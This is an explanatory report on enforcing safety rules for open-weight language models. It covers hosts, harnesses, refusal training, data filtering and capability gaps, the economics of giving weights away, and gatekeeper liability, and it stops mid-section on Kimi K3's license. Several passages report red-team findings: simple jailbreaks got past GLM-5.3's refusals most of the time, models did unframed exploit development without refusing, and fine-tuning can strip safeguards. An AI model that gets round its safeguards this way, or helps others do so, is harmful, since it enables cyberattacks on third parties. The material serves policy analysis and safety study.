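# Where safety controls can live when model weights are given away

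## What does a developer lose control of when it publishes weights?

A trained large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model by sending requests to a service. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude are closed models of this kind. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are usually called open-weight, whatever conditions their licenses set. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, counts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM among them. "Open source" is a stricter term that also requires the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the usual definition's requirement for information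 about the data. The distinction hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model.

Anyone who downloads the weights still needs hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the previous version on data-center chips in the cloud when testing it, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Many users prefer to pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access. The alternative is self-hosting, where users run the model on machines they own or rent.

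Hosting is a complement of the weights, meaning it is worth more when the weights are cheaper or better. A company that gives away the central product and sells hosting, features or support around it runs an open-core business. A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of the model, but many people may still pay for hosting or other related products, and whoever sells those products might be able to apply safety rules.

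An enforcement point is a place where someone can see a use, judge it against a rule and refuse it. A company that keeps records but cannot refuse anyone has no enforcement point. Users route around an enforcement point when they get the same result by a path that avoids it. How many do so depends on the switching cost, which is the money and time they spend, the quality they give up and the risk they take on by moving to another path. Displacement is the part of the forbidden activity that moves elsewhere when someone imposes a control.

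### One request, from user to tool and back

When a programmer asks a coding assistant why a program keeps crashing, the request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that makes it an agent, able to pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. The harness adds instructions and some of the programmer's files and sends everything to a server, which runs the model. The model may return an answer, but more often it returns a tool call, such as a request to run a test or open a page. If its permissions allow the call, the harness runs it and sends the result to the server along with everything that went before.

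A long task repeats this loop of tool calls and results hundreds of times. Whoever runs the server sees the opening question, each tool call before it runs, and most of the results.

| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model, bought from a host | Open-weight model, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The developer, another software company or the user | The developer, another software company or the user | The user, who can change it or write a new one |
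| Server | The developer, or a cloud company under contract to it | The host | The user |
| Weights | The developer | The host, for its own copy | The user, for their own copy |
| Tool | Whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool | Whoever runs the tool |

Publishing weights changes who holds the weights and the server, but not who runs the tools, and it changes little about the harness. A developer of open weights is often also a host (Z.ai sells access to its own models), and on its own servers it can do anything Anthropic can. Elsewhere, the server belongs to the user or to a company the developer may have no dealings with. If it belongs to the user, the user would have to apply the rules meant to restrain them.

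### The safeguards that need a server

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use or harmful behavior of a model. A closed service can combine several. It can check who customers are before opening accounts, and it can limit its riskiest models to customers it has vetted more closely. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5, the version of its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organizations it has vetted, as the reporters Baptista and Chen note. A closed service can also run classifiers, smaller models that score each request and reply for signs of harm, and block any message that scores too high. It can monitor an account across sessions for patterns that no single conversation would show, and it can ban accounts.

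A developer that publishes weights also loses the ability to change or withdraw the model for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published and which users download more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted access to it. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 a day later, and no comparable order could recall them.

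Account checks, classifiers, monitoring, bans, updates and withdrawal all depend on control of the server. A developer that publishes weights has only partial substitutes. It can publish a classifier alongside the weights, which helps well-meaning companies, but Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off. It can also publish a corrected version and hope people adopt it, or delete its own download page. None of these measures changes the copies other people already have. A company that hosts the model can apply most of the server-side safeguards to its own customers, but the host decides whether to do so.

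A developer keeps control of its weights until it publishes them, and Z.ai made some use of that control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use the model during that time. Z.ai then released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require registration for their most capable hacking models and can keep that requirement for as long as they like. Two weeks is enough time to test a model and tighten its training, but very little time for the rest of the world to repair its software.

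### Why safeguards inside the weights do not settle the matter

Every copy of the weights starts out with one kind of safeguard, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and that training is stored in the weights. If these refusals held up, losing control of the server would matter much less.

CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 show how much such refusals depend on the wording of a request. The model refused most of the thirty requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, and it continued to refuse when testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks in exploit development, the building of working attacks on software flaws, each of which could run for up to 300 turns. CAISI took this to mean that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when nobody frames the work as malicious.

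Better refusal training would probably provide only limited help here, because defenders also build exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing. The same request can come from a bank's security team or from someone trying to rob the bank. The operator of a closed service can also check the user's account, its history and any vetting. Refusals trained into the weights can depend only on the conversation, which the user writes.

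Other models have done no better. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted exploit development and offensive operations without interference from its safeguards. (AISI, the AI Security Institute, is CAISI's British counterpart.) DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, but they got past the refusals with almost no effort.

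In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, figures that Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, repeats from Anthropic's tests. In April, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too risky for general release. By the autumn, anyone could download GLM-5.3 for free, while access to Mythos Preview, which was only slightly better at this task, required vetting.

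Anthropic is unlikely to have the direction wrong, although it sells the closed alternative and readers may discount its view of a competitor for that reason. The government testers had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

All of these tests used unmodified copies. Someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified specifically to disable safeguards. They add that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious. The difference between a 5% and a 64% bypass rate therefore matters mainly for people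 who use the model through a host and cannot change the weights, and is almost irrelevant for a determined self-hoster.

Blanco reports that on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to the model. Lambert took this to weaken the case for banning open models. It is some evidence for that view, but such an attack would be hard to trace to the model. A self-hosted model leaves no records with a company that might report them, and victims can rarely tell which model an intruder used. Five or six weeks is also a short time. Fasano and colleagues grant that the same abilities help people who defend systems.

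### Leaving the ability out

If people can remove a model's refusals, its developer can try to limit what the model learns by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Someone who wants the missing ability then has to teach it to the model, which is harder than removing a refusal.

The evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it substantially reduced what models knew about biological threats. One method used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. They tentatively conclude that filtering works well when it removes a whole scientific domain and badly when it targets a niche topic or an attitude, such as the readiness to refuse. In hacking, attack and defense draw on much the same knowledge, and they consider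 it an open question whether filtering can limit attack without also limiting defense.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much this loss of control matters depends on what the downloadable models can do. If they were years behind the most capable models, losing control of them would matter little.

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the best estimate for hacking, a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that did about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a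 closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer such tests and the simulated networks have no active defenders.

In April, though, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would follow. At first they did not. In July Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the attack in one of ten tries, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

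GLM-5.3 arrived a month later. If Anthropic's comparison of 50 against 56 is fair, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on exploits in under five months, which is within AISI's range even after the April jump. By then, the closed models had improved too. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own figures for building exploits as 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model but still short of the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

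Measures of general ability show similar gaps between open-weight and closed models. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI and estimates 4.4 months from its own analysis of the length of tasks models can handle. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest count, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December 2026.

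The safeguards of a closed service mostly delay unrestricted access to a model's abilities. An ability that a company now keeps behind vetting and classifiers will probably be available without them in three to seven months, and AISI treats that interval as the time defenders have to prepare. The later version also tends to be cheaper. One full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

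## Why give weights away, and where is the money made instead?

A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell a model it paid to train. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models, and OpenAI and Google publish those of weaker ones. Companies gave away software that was expensive to develop long before anyone trained a language model, and those that spent the most on it usually sold something else.

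Joel Spolsky, a programmer who had worked at Microsoft, explained the pattern in his blog post *Strategy Letter V* (2002). When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there and need hotel rooms, so hotel owners gain. Any company gains in this way when its complements, the products people use alongside its own, get cheaper. It therefore wants them to sell at the commodity price, the low price that results when many sellers offer indistinguishable goods. *Laws of Tech* suggests that Spolsky probably took the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

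Microsoft followed this strategy with the personal computer. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to everyone else. Hundreds of manufacturers then competed to sell nearly identical machines at thin margins, and each machine needed an operating system. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell software for web servers.

The strategy can fail. Netscape's server business did poorly, and its next owner dropped it. Spolsky criticizes Sun Microsystems more harshly. Sun made its money from computers, but it promoted free software and Java, a language whose programs run on any manufacturer's computers. Customers could then buy most of what Sun sold more cheaply elsewhere. A lab that gives away its weights and has no advantage in hosting is in much the same position.

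### A worked example

The mathematics goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one company controlling all the copper used to make brass and another controlling all the zinc. He showed that the two companies would together charge more and earn less than a single company selling both metals, because each ignores how raising its own price reduces the other's sales.

Weights and hosting work the same way. Suppose the number of customers for a model is 100 minus the combined price of its weights and hosting. Copying the weights costs nothing, and hosting costs 10 per customer. One company owns the weights, another is the only host, and each chooses its best price given the other's. The developer's best price is half the difference between 100 and the host's price, and the host's is half the difference between 110 and the developer's price. Both prices are best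 only when the developer charges 30 and the host charges 40. The total is 70, so 30 customers buy, and each company earns 900.

If the developer instead gives the weights away and there is still only one host, the host charges 55, gets 45 customers and earns 2,025, which is more than the 1,800 the two companies made together. If the developer is that host, it keeps the full 2,025 and loses nothing by charging zero for the weights. But if many hosts compete, the price falls to the cost of 10, the number of customers rises to 90, and nobody makes a profit.

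The profit comes back as soon as something else is scarce. Suppose chips are the entire cost of hosting, and only one company makes them. That company can charge the hosts 55 per customer and earn 2,025. A developer that keeps its weights closed and lets many clouds compete to run them earns the same amount by charging 45 on top of the clouds' 10.

| Market | Total price | Customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
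| One developer, one host | 70 | 30 | 900 each |
| Free weights, one host | 55 | 45 | 2,025 to the host |
| Free weights, many hosts | 10 | 90 | None |
| Free weights, many hosts, one chip maker | 55 | 45 | 2,025 to the chip maker |
| Closed weights, many hosts | 55 | 45 | 2,025 to the developer |

So whoever sells the complement that stays scarce earns the margin. This matters for safety because screening customers costs money. If one of many competing hosts spends 1 per customer on screening, it has to charge 11, and all its customers leave for hosts that charge 10. A host with no competitors could spend the same amount, raise its price to 55.50 and still earn about 1,980. Real hosts differ in speed and reliability, so they keep some margin and some loyal customers, but competition still discourages them from spending on screening.

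### Open core and its weak point

A developer that publishes weights and sells hosting would like to be the only host, but it can't stop others from hosting the same model. Open-core software companies have had this problem for years, mostly with Amazon, whose cloud division sold their free programs as hosted services.

Several of them responded by changing their licenses. MongoDB, which makes a database, did so in October 2018. Under its new terms, anyone who sells the database as a service has to publish the source code of everything used to run that service, which no large cloud company wants to do. Three months later Amazon launched DocumentDB, a database that uses MongoDB's interface but runs on Amazon's own code.

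Elastic restricted the license for its search engine in 2021. Amazon took the last version under the old license and developed it separately, as a "fork" called OpenSearch. HashiCorp restricted the license for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, in August 2023, and by September the Linux Foundation had taken in a fork called OpenTofu. Redis changed its database's license in March 2024, and within about a week Amazon, Google and Oracle were backing a fork called Valkey. Elastic and Redis both brought back an open-source license later, but by then the forks had their own users.

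None of this ruined the companies. MongoDB earns most of its revenue from its own hosting service, and IBM paid $6.4 billion for HashiCorp. But the new licenses covered only new versions, and a competitor with enough programmers could continue developing the last version released under the old license.

A lab that tightened its license would have the same trouble with models it had already released, but it would be in a stronger position with the next one. Programmers can keep a fork of a database up to date, whereas a host that wants a successor to GLM-5.2 has to pay to train one or wait for someone else to release one. Since models go out of date within months, a lab can shut out competing hosts by keeping its next model to itself. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Meta did roughly this. Meta released Llama's weights through 2025, then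 in April 2026 offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and service. Withholding the next model works only if no other lab releases the weights of one that is about as good, and at the moment several do.

### Who gains from free weights

Chip makers have the simplest motive for giving weights away, since every free model gives someone a reason to buy chips. Nvidia trains and publishes its own Nemotron models. Spolsky thought hardware companies would find it very hard to commoditize software, because programs are so rarely interchangeable. Matt Rickard's *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era* argues that cloud computing has reversed this and that hardware is now commoditizing software. Open-weight models fit Rickard's account well.

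Cloud companies benefit similarly because they rent out the machines that run the models. Xu and colleagues note that Alibaba charges companies to run its Qwen models on its cloud. In July 2026, cloud firms joined model developers and open-source organizations in a public letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. That may well be true, but cloud firms would also be expected to argue it because they sell the computing needed to run open models.

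Specialist hosts could not exist without open weights, but of the businesses in the table, they come closest to making no profit. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counted 131 companies serving models through its marketplace, up from 78 a year earlier, and several often sell the same model. Harness sellers buy models, so they want models to be cheap and easy to swap. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, combines models from several developers. A harness seller can keep a margin if customers are attached to the harness itself.

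The labs' reasons for giving weights away are the hardest to explain. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert writes that Chinese labs began to publish weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco area. Lambert adds that China's economic planners want wide adoption first and profits later, as with cars and solar panels.

A shortage of computing power probably makes it easier for a lab to decide to give weights away. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. A lab loses little when other hosts serve customers that it lacks the capacity to serve itself.

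### Most of the tokens, little of the money

Hosts bill by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Vercel sells a gateway, which is software that forwards requests from applications to many models, and publishes monthly figures on which models its customers use and what they spend. The gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
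|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The figures up to June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and those for July from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), which also reports a one-day record of 62% of tokens on 22 August. By mid-October the open-weight share had passed 70% for the first time, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

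OpenRouter found a similar pattern on its own platform. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

Price accounts for the difference between the two shares. Vaughan-Nichols calculates from the August data that a token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. Better models explain only part of that premium. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud and found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. That is about the gap to expect from the worked example when anyone can host a model.

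People seem to choose models by task, using cheap models for bulk work and expensive ones where mistakes would be serious. Vercel reports that in July DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on its gateway, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money spent on coding.

However, the open-weight share of spending more than doubled in July, and over 90% of that growth went to Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models sold for more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. Part of the higher price covers the cost of running larger models, and the figures do not separate cost from margin. Still, customers were willing to pay much more for an open-weight model when it was good enough.

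These numbers have several limitations. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns that one gateway does not represent the whole market, and that companies using a gateway are by definition those that like to switch. Vercel values spending at list prices, which ignores discounts, and the numbers exclude self-hosted use. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and relies partly on how well three specialist hosts are doing, because Amazon and Microsoft do not seem to break out their usage by type of model.

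Vercel's June and July shares count only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serving their own models. The open-weight tokens in those figures therefore went to the developers' own services, where server-side safeguards are still possible. The figures exclude an unknown amount of use through independent hosts or on users' own machines.

### Two formal models of openness

Economists have tried to work out how open a profit-seeking developer will choose to be. In the model that Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, set out, a developer offers a general model and a specialist adapts it for some particular use. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 for an unreleased model to 1 for one with every component public and no restrictions. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue, the developer chooses ω, and the specialist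 decides how much to improve the model. Revenue is equal to the model's final performance. The specialist's best choice is to raise performance by

ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where δ is the developer's bargained share of revenue and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. If δ is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the specialist adds 0.175 at ω = 0.5 and 0.45 at ω = 1. More openness makes the model cheaper to adapt and leaves the specialist more of the revenue.

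The developer has to weigh that improvement against its own lost revenue. As ω rises, the developer has a smaller claim on revenue but gains in reputation. It also saves on hosting, which the specialist pays for. Qiu and colleagues find that a developer with a weak model often chooses partial openness because it needs the specialist's improvements. A developer with a strong model prefers to keep it closed, even when openness would greatly help its reputation. They see the same pattern in how open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

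The paper then adds a regulator that fines any developer whose model falls below a set level of openness. How good the model was to begin with determines whether a bigger fine or a stricter threshold changes the developer's choice more.

The paper acknowledges that a single scale of openness is a simplification and that its proofs depend on particular cost functions. A more serious problem is that its economic model leaves out open-core businesses. In the model, a fully open developer earns only reputation and cannot charge for hosting or support, though Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba all do. The model therefore probably understates how willing a strong lab is to publish. It implies that Kimi K3 should have stayed closed, since Kimi K3 came second and third on two general rankings when it appeared, according to Interconnects.

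Xu and colleagues, in a paper revised in November 2026, study competition between developers over two periods. In the first period, an established developer sets a license fee and a level of openness, and a company they call the deployer builds a product on its model. A competing developer arrives in the second. The deployer's experience with the first model makes it cheaper to keep using that model, but openness makes the competitor's model easier to adopt because the deployer can reuse published tools and settings.

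As that experience becomes more valuable, the developer's best level of openness falls and then rises. When the experience is worth little, the deployer will leave anyway, so the developer opens up fully to encourage use and charges a high fee while it can. When it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee and restricts openness to make leaving harder. When it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to build up use and can afford to be more open again, though not completely.

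If the law requires full openness, a developer that was charging a low fee to keep a deployer as a customer may stop trying to keep it and raise the fee. The deployer then invests less in its product, and everyone together can end up worse off, which the paper calls an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models. Subsidies can also backfire, because the developer may raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

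Experience with one model does not seem to keep customers of Vercel's gateway with that model for long. Changing models there takes one line of code, and Vercel reports that in July three-quarters of the larger teams shifted at least a tenth of their use to different models. Spolsky had noted that office workers would not leave Microsoft Office even for a free alternative. Models look much easier to swap than that, at least for customers who already use a gateway. If so, the openness trap and lock-in to any one lab are both less of a worry.

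However, the theory fits freely downloadable weights only loosely. It assumes that the developer collects a fee each time the deployer uses its model, even at full openness. If the weights were published, the deployer could switch to another host, and competition would push the fee toward zero. The results apply better to a developer that publishes tools and documentation around a service it runs itself. Neither paper quantifies the harm from misuse, so a regulator can't use either one to determine how much openness is safe.

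### Do open weights discourage investment?

Even if free weights push prices toward cost, someone still has to pay for the next training run. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, raised this problem after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Ball argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in more advanced models, and expected a world dominated by them to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

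In Interconnects, Lambert agrees with Ball about the economics. Lambert argues that strong open-weight models cut closed labs' margins, which leaves less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect the labs to be worth less in the long run, so new funding is harder to raise. But Lambert still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies, and thinks some slowing is good for society because it spreads the benefits more widely and gives people more time to deal with new capabilities.

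*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes Ball's argument. It says that cheap, interchangeable models do not require a state provider, since private companies and volunteers already supply open-source software. Such models do not necessarily end investment either. Linux copied much of what Windows did and became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and the profits moved to other products. Stout also argues that Ball cannot hold both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will end investment in it. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones are no threat, and if they switch, the best models were not worth their price.

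Stout is persuasive about communism but too quick about investment, because a lead can be valuable and still be too short to recover the cost of training. If the closed developer in the worked example earns 2,025 a month until a free equivalent appears, and nothing after that, a seven-month lead brings in 14,175 and a four-month lead 8,100. A training run that costs 10,000 makes money in the first case and loses money in the second, even though customers paid full price throughout the lead. The interval between closed and open-weight models has been getting shorter, as Ball's argument requires.

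So far, market growth has more than made up for this. The four largest American labs' share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, but total spending rose 37%, so at list prices those labs still took in about 28% more than in June. On OpenRouter, spending grew more than eightfold between early January and late November, and most of it still went to closed models.

This growth shows signs of slowing. OpenRouter notes that spending has not kept up with use since early October. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that AI spending by American businesses rose only 1.65% in October, based on data from the payments company Ramp. In the same data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms. These heavy users have the most to save by moving work to cheaper models, and if they did, the closed labs' income could shrink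 quickly. Ball's prediction has not come true, but there is some reason to take it seriously.

Stout also doubts that anyone could give away models now and raise prices later, since the free copies would still be around. Meta's change of course suggests how a lab might still charge later by keeping its next model closed once people rely on the old ones.

Stout argues that firms selling access to models may be able to prevent misuse at the lowest cost, because they see accounts, payments and patterns of use. For an open-weight model, many of those firms are competing hosts, which have the least profit to spend on prevention.

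## What makes a paid layer a place where a rule can be enforced?

Stout's proposal follows a common legal strategy of enforcing rules through businesses that neither commit the offense nor gain much from it. Governments hold accountants responsible for some of their clients' frauds, for example, and penalize employers who hire people with no right to work. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such third parties liable. A gatekeeper in this sense can stop misconduct by withholding cooperation that the wrongdoer needs, whereas a whistleblower can only report it.

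Kraakman concluded that the strategy is likely to succeed only under four conditions:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers themselves would deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they can turn to.
- Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

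Hacking with an open-weight model seems to meet the condition that penalties fail to deter wrongdoers, since attackers often work anonymously or from countries that will not extradite them. It probably also meets the condition that gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to screen, because competing hosts cannot easily recover the cost.

The condition about other suppliers is much harder to meet. A bar that refuses to serve a drunk customer achieves little if the bar next door will. An auditor who refuses to approve false accounts has real power, mainly because a listed company must have an audit and the same law binds every other auditor.

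Some legal scholars doubt that these conditions are ever easy to satisfy. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where combining it with penalties on the guilty individuals and companies deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is very difficult to show. But the article is about corporate wrongdoing, where prosecutors can usually identify the company and seize its assets. Direct penalties are a weaker alternative against someone who uses a downloaded model to break into a bank, because prosecutors often cannot find that person.

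### The cheapest place to prevent harm

Stout's argument uses a related idea, the least-cost avoider, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in a 1970 book on accident law. If several parties could prevent a harm, the law should generally put the responsibility on whoever can do it most cheaply. A saw manufacturer can fit a blade guard for a few dollars, which is cheaper than training every buyer to avoid accidents. Stout thinks companies selling access to models may be in the manufacturer's position.

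The comparison has to count only the harm that a measure prevents, not harm that moves elsewhere. Suppose a host can block an attacker for $10, while the target would have to spend $1,000 to repair the flaw the attacker wants to use. If 19 of every 20 blocked attackers carry on by another path, the host spends $200 for each attack it prevents, which is still cheaper than the repair. If 199 of every 200 carry on, the host spends $2,000 and the repair is cheaper. The share of attackers who switch paths therefore has to be very high to outweigh a large difference in cost, but it may be that high when anyone can freely download the weights.

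### Four tests for any layer

These two theories suggest four tests for a host, a harness or any other layer between the weights and the user.

To enforce a rule, the company needs to see enough of the request and its context to tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. The text alone may not be enough, because defenders and thieves can ask for the same exploit.

**Can it refuse?** A company that only receives monthly usage totals might discover misuse, but by then the work is finished.

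A rule is easier to enforce at a paid layer that is hard to replace. That depends on all the other suppliers available to the user, including the user's own machine. If one company is strict and a hundred others are lax, users can easily replace the strict one, however good its safeguards are.

**Does the company gain or lose by refusing?** Refusals cost it sales and annoy customers, but they can also protect it from lawsuits, bad publicity or the loss of a valuable contract.

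A rule can't be enforced through a company that can't see misuse or has no reason to stop it. A company that meets both conditions but is easy to replace can stop misuse on its own service while the same misuse continues elsewhere. The law can change a company's incentives and how easily it can be replaced more readily than it can make misuse visible. Fines make it costly to ignore misuse, and a rule that binds all suppliers makes each of them harder to replace.

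Several layers together may also be able to enforce a rule that none could enforce alone. *Multiple Gatekeepers* extends the theory to securities deals, in which the ability of lawyers, banks and accountants to deter fraud can depend on one another. An agent's work similarly passes through several companies. A host may see a plan without learning whose computer it targets, while the company that runs the targeted service sees only a login attempt. Sharing information would help both, but each may do less because it expects the other to catch the problem.

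### When refused users go elsewhere

A rule is easier to enforce at a layer that is hard to replace. In a simple model, let *v* be the value of a forbidden use to a particular user, and *s* the cost of switching to a replacement layer. If a control refuses the user, they switch if *v* is greater than *s*, and give up otherwise.

Suppose a host has 1,000 users. Forty-five are casual misusers who value the forbidden use at $100 each, and five are determined misusers who value it at $50,000 each, perhaps because they expect to extort that much from a victim. The switching cost is $500, and the host correctly identifies and refuses all fifty. The casual misusers give up because switching would cost more than the use is worth to them. The determined ones leave because $500 is only 1% of what they hope to gain.

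Suppose the host's control stops 45 casual misusers, who would each have done 1 unit of harm, but fails to stop 5 determined ones, who each do 100 units. The host can truthfully report that it stopped 90% of misusers, but the control prevented only 45 of 545 units of harm, or about 8%.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that determined misusers do far more harm. If each does *m* times as much as a casual one, the share of harm prevented is

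45 / (45 + 5*m*)

which is 90% when *m* is 1, 50% when *m* is 9 and 8% when *m* is 100. A large *m* seems plausible for hacking, since the people who expect to steal the most will also go to the most trouble. It is less plausible for something like sexual images of classmates, where a teenager with only a passing interest can do severe damage. An easily avoided control may therefore be worth a great deal against one kind of misuse and very little against another.

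Controls also block some honest users. Suppose the host wrongly refuses 50 of them, such as security researchers, each with work worth $2,000. That is more than the cost of switching, so they leave too and get their work done elsewhere. Switching costs them $25,000 in total, or about $556 for each unit of harm the control prevented. The host loses 55 customers, including these 50.

In this example, making the control harder to get around helps only if the switching cost rises by a very large amount.

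| Switching cost | Misusers stopped | Harm prevented | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 545 | $2,500 |
| $500 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 545 | $25,000 |
| $5,000 | 45 of 50 | 45 of 545 | $100,000 |
| $60,000 | 50 of 50 | 545 of 545 | $100,000 |

Raising the switching cost from $500 to $5,000 stops no additional misusers, because the determined ones still gain far more than they pay to switch. But honest users now find switching too expensive, so they abandon work worth $100,000. The determined misusers give up only when the switching cost exceeds $50,000. Honest users still lose $100,000 at that point, but this is only about $183 per unit of harm prevented.

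Wrongly refusing fewer people would help at any switching cost. If the host in the $500 case vets the people it refused and readmits 40 of the 50 honest ones, the total cost to honest users falls to $5,000. Misuse increases only if a determined misuser also passes the vetting.

Real users do not fall into such neat groups. Some can also leave the paid layer more easily than others, and these probably include the more dangerous users, since someone capable of a serious attack is also likely to be able to run a model without help. Leaving can also get easier over time as hardware gets cheaper and better open-weight models appear. Only measurement can settle how many refused users leave.

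### What the Kimi K3 license asks for

A developer might make hosts harder to replace by putting the same conditions on all of them. Moonshot gained some of the power to do this when it published Kimi K3's weights under a new license on 27 July 2026. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the previous license, for Kimi K2, added only one condition to a standard permissive license, requiring very large commercial products to display the model's name. The new license keeps that condition and adds one for hosts.

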